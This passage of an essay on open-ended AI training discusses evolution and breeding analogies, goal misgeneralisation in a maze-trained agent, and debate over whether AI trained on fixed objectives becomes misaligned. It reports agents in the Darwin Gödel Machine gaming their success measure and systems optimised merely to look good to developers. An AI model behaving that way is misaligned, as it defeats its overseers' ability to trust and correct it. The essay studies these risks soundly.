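A stronger version of the premise is that systems built with current methods cannot cope with unfamiliar environments. Success in new interactive environments would count against this claim. AdA adapted to tasks it had not seen, but those tasks came from the same task space as its training tasks.

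Even a high score in completely new environments would not show that fixed objectives are enough unless the developer disclosed how it trained the model. The model might have trained on tasks that became harder as it improved, on environments that another model generated, or on a large fixed mixture. Without that information, outsiders also could not tell how closely the training environments resembled the test, and a close resemblance would make the score weaker evidence of adaptability.

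To support the premise, researchers would have to compare two training runs with the same model, tasks and computation, one with an objective that changes over time and the other with a fixed mixture. They would then need to show that any gap between them persists as the models grow, because "cannot" is a claim about every fixed objective, including ones nobody has tried. A high score on unfamiliar environments would not show open-ended discovery, since solving a finite set of environments is different from continuing to produce new ideas.

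### One broad criterion

The systems that generate tasks, opponents or rewards all keep some outer criterion fixed. POET keeps its score limits, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its benchmark, and *Habitats* keeps its survival rule. A critic could object that these systems only have a more elaborate fixed objective, not the kind of pressure evolution had.

A fixed outer rule does not distinguish systems such as POET from natural selection, which has one too. If a rule such as "keep whatever survives" counts as a fixed objective, then so does reproduction, and evolution produced minds under a fixed objective. If only the traits currently favoured count as the objective, then POET's objective also changes, because the terrains its robots must cross keep changing.

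Some theories of open-endedness even require such a rule. According to Hughes and colleagues, in 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions for open-ended evolution. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and new individuals must create new ways of meeting it. Individuals must also decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their encoding must not limit how complex they can become. All four conditions can hold under a single criterion as long as there are always new ways to meet it. Trees, for example, gave other plants something to climb and animals somewhere to live.

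Existing systems offer much less. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing novelty once its robots can solve every terrain its obstacle settings allow, and they attribute AdA's plateau to the limits of its task space and network size. They suggest using the internet as an environment, or training networks to simulate worlds and generate many more kinds of task. These environments would be broader, but nobody has shown that they would be broad enough. Evolution also had far more time and larger populations than any of these systems, so a broad criterion might still need an impractical amount of computation.

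A broad criterion also gives the designer less control. A rule that rewards only survival accepts any behaviour that leads to it, including behaviour the designer would have rejected. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes this point about evolution. If the only feedback is which genes spread, the drives that evolve will depend on accidents of the environment. In machine learning, developers can give detailed feedback on billions of examples, which narrows the range of solutions training can find. A designer who broadens the criterion in the hope of more novelty gives up some of this control.

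### What a system learns to value

A trained system can end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Humans are the usual example. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that natural selection optimised people for genetic fitness alone, yet the concept of genetic fitness plays no part in their motives. People love their children but do not try to spread their genes as widely as possible. By analogy, an AI might end up with goals that bear no resemblance to its training objective.

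Sotala disagrees with this account of human history. He argues that selection favoured many separate desires, such as having sex, raising children and making art, and that people still have these desires. He also thinks modern contraception changed less than it seems to have, because people limited family size long before it existed, and foragers have usually had fewer children than farmers. He cites a 2022 study in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, so the other 78% had or wanted them. In his view, people who choose not to have children give more weight to other desires that selection also favoured.

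From this, Sotala infers that AI could be better aligned, meaning it would more reliably pursue what its developers intended. Evolution kept changing what it favoured, and humans ended up with competing desires. Developers can reward the same thing throughout training, so the result should be more consistent. He treats this as weak evidence and warns against relying on analogies.

Sotala's critics think the danger does not depend on whether the objective is constant. Some human drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, do not prescribe particular actions. When people learned how diseases work, old motives led them to do something completely new and eradicate smallpox. An AI with such drives could also start to behave very differently when its abilities or circumstances changed, even if its training had rewarded one thing throughout. Sotala replies that people in the distant past would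 have understood the wish to end a disease. If an AI extended its values to new situations similarly, people might well be happy with the result.

A simple experiment supports the critics. Researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. The reward had never changed, but going to the cheese and going to the upper right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't favour the intended goal over the accidental one. One could say in Sotala's defence that the mouse was doing what training had reinforced, and that anyone who had examined its training could have predicted this. But they would have had to notice the coincidence, which is harder with a large model and a huge amount of data.

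Varying the mazes while keeping the reward constant could have prevented this mistake. If the cheese had appeared in each of the four corners equally often, a mouse that always went to the upper right would have found it only 25% of the time, so training would have favoured the intended goal.

Changing the reward itself might have the opposite effect. If training rewarded finding the cheese in some phases and avoiding it in others, no single goal would earn high rewards throughout. The mouse might learn to work out which phase it was in, the way Sandbrink and colleagues' network identified its current task from recent errors. Its goal in a new maze might then be hard to predict. This is speculation, because the experiments with switching goals measured performance and network structure rather than what a system pursues in unfamiliar situations.

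### Breeding as an alternative analogy

Training also resembles selective breeding, since developers choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. This analogy seems more encouraging than the one with natural selection, because people bred wolves into dogs, most of which are friendly and loyal. Gradient descent also gives developers finer control than breeders have, because each example can adjust every parameter, whereas breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear.

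But breeding can go wrong even if the breeder selects for the same thing in every generation. *The Standard Analogy* mentions insects that were selected for smaller groups and began to eat larvae instead of having fewer young. It also describes an attempt to breed chickens that lay more eggs. Selecting the best layers in each coop produced aggressive birds that made their neighbours less productive.

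Suppose four hens each lay 5 eggs a week, 20 in total. One becomes a bully and lays 6, while stress reduces the other three to 4 each. The coop now produces 18 eggs, but a breeder who compares individual hens will choose the bully. Selecting whole coops by their total would avoid this mistake. Neither criterion changes, but only the coop total measures what the breeder wants.

The optimist in the dialogue concludes that developers can avoid such surprises by thinking carefully about the pressures they apply. The pessimist replies that a system optimised to look good to its developers will of course look good to them. The dog analogy cannot settle this dispute because dogs never became more intelligent than their breeders, so we can learn little from their friendliness about whether good behaviour would survive such a change.

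Pope rejects the comparison with human evolution because evolution shaped the brain's learning process only indirectly, through genes. The brain then performed about a billion updates for every generation of selection, with no supervision from evolution. Pope argues that no sensible AI developer would copy this arrangement, so human evolution offers no evidence that AI will become misaligned. He expects alignment methods to keep working in most cases, even if AI systems start to improve quickly by helping with research or seeking out their own training data.

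Pope's argument applies less well to a system designed to resemble evolution. If developers let agents learn for long periods without supervision and intervened only by removing those that failed to survive, they would recreate some of the conditions he thinks made evolution a special case. Most of the systems described earlier work very differently, since they frequently score agents on specific tasks.

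### Overseeing open-ended systems

Hughes and colleagues consider safety a central problem of open-endedness research. They describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, which becomes more dangerous when a system can act in the real world and keep learning there. The system may discover things with harmful uses, pursue the wrong goal, like the mouse in the maze, or exploit a flaw in how its designers measure success, as some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Hughes and colleagues suggest adapting existing methods for safe exploration, including penalties for large side effects.

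People also have to understand what the system produces in order to supervise it. Hughes and colleagues' definition also requires that people can learn from the products, so they hope research on safety and research on usefulness will support each other. But learnability is a weak safeguard. People's predictions may improve but still be too poor or too late to prevent harm. The observer's loss may also leave out a product's dangerous features.

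Understanding a system does not guarantee control over it. A developer who dislikes what an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does can change its reward, but an open-ended system may have no well-defined objective to change, and it is supposed to be unpredictable. Hughes and colleagues propose that people help choose what the system explores, and that it alert them to unexpected and possibly important results. Nobody yet knows how to steer such a system towards a goal without making it less open-ended.

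They also warn that society may struggle to adapt to a stream of new inventions, and that interactions between people and AI systems could be dangerous even if each part is safe by itself. Most of these concerns are predictions rather than findings, and many also apply to AI systems trained on fixed objectives. The problem of steering is more specific to open-ended systems, because people build them for the same unpredictability that makes them hard to control.
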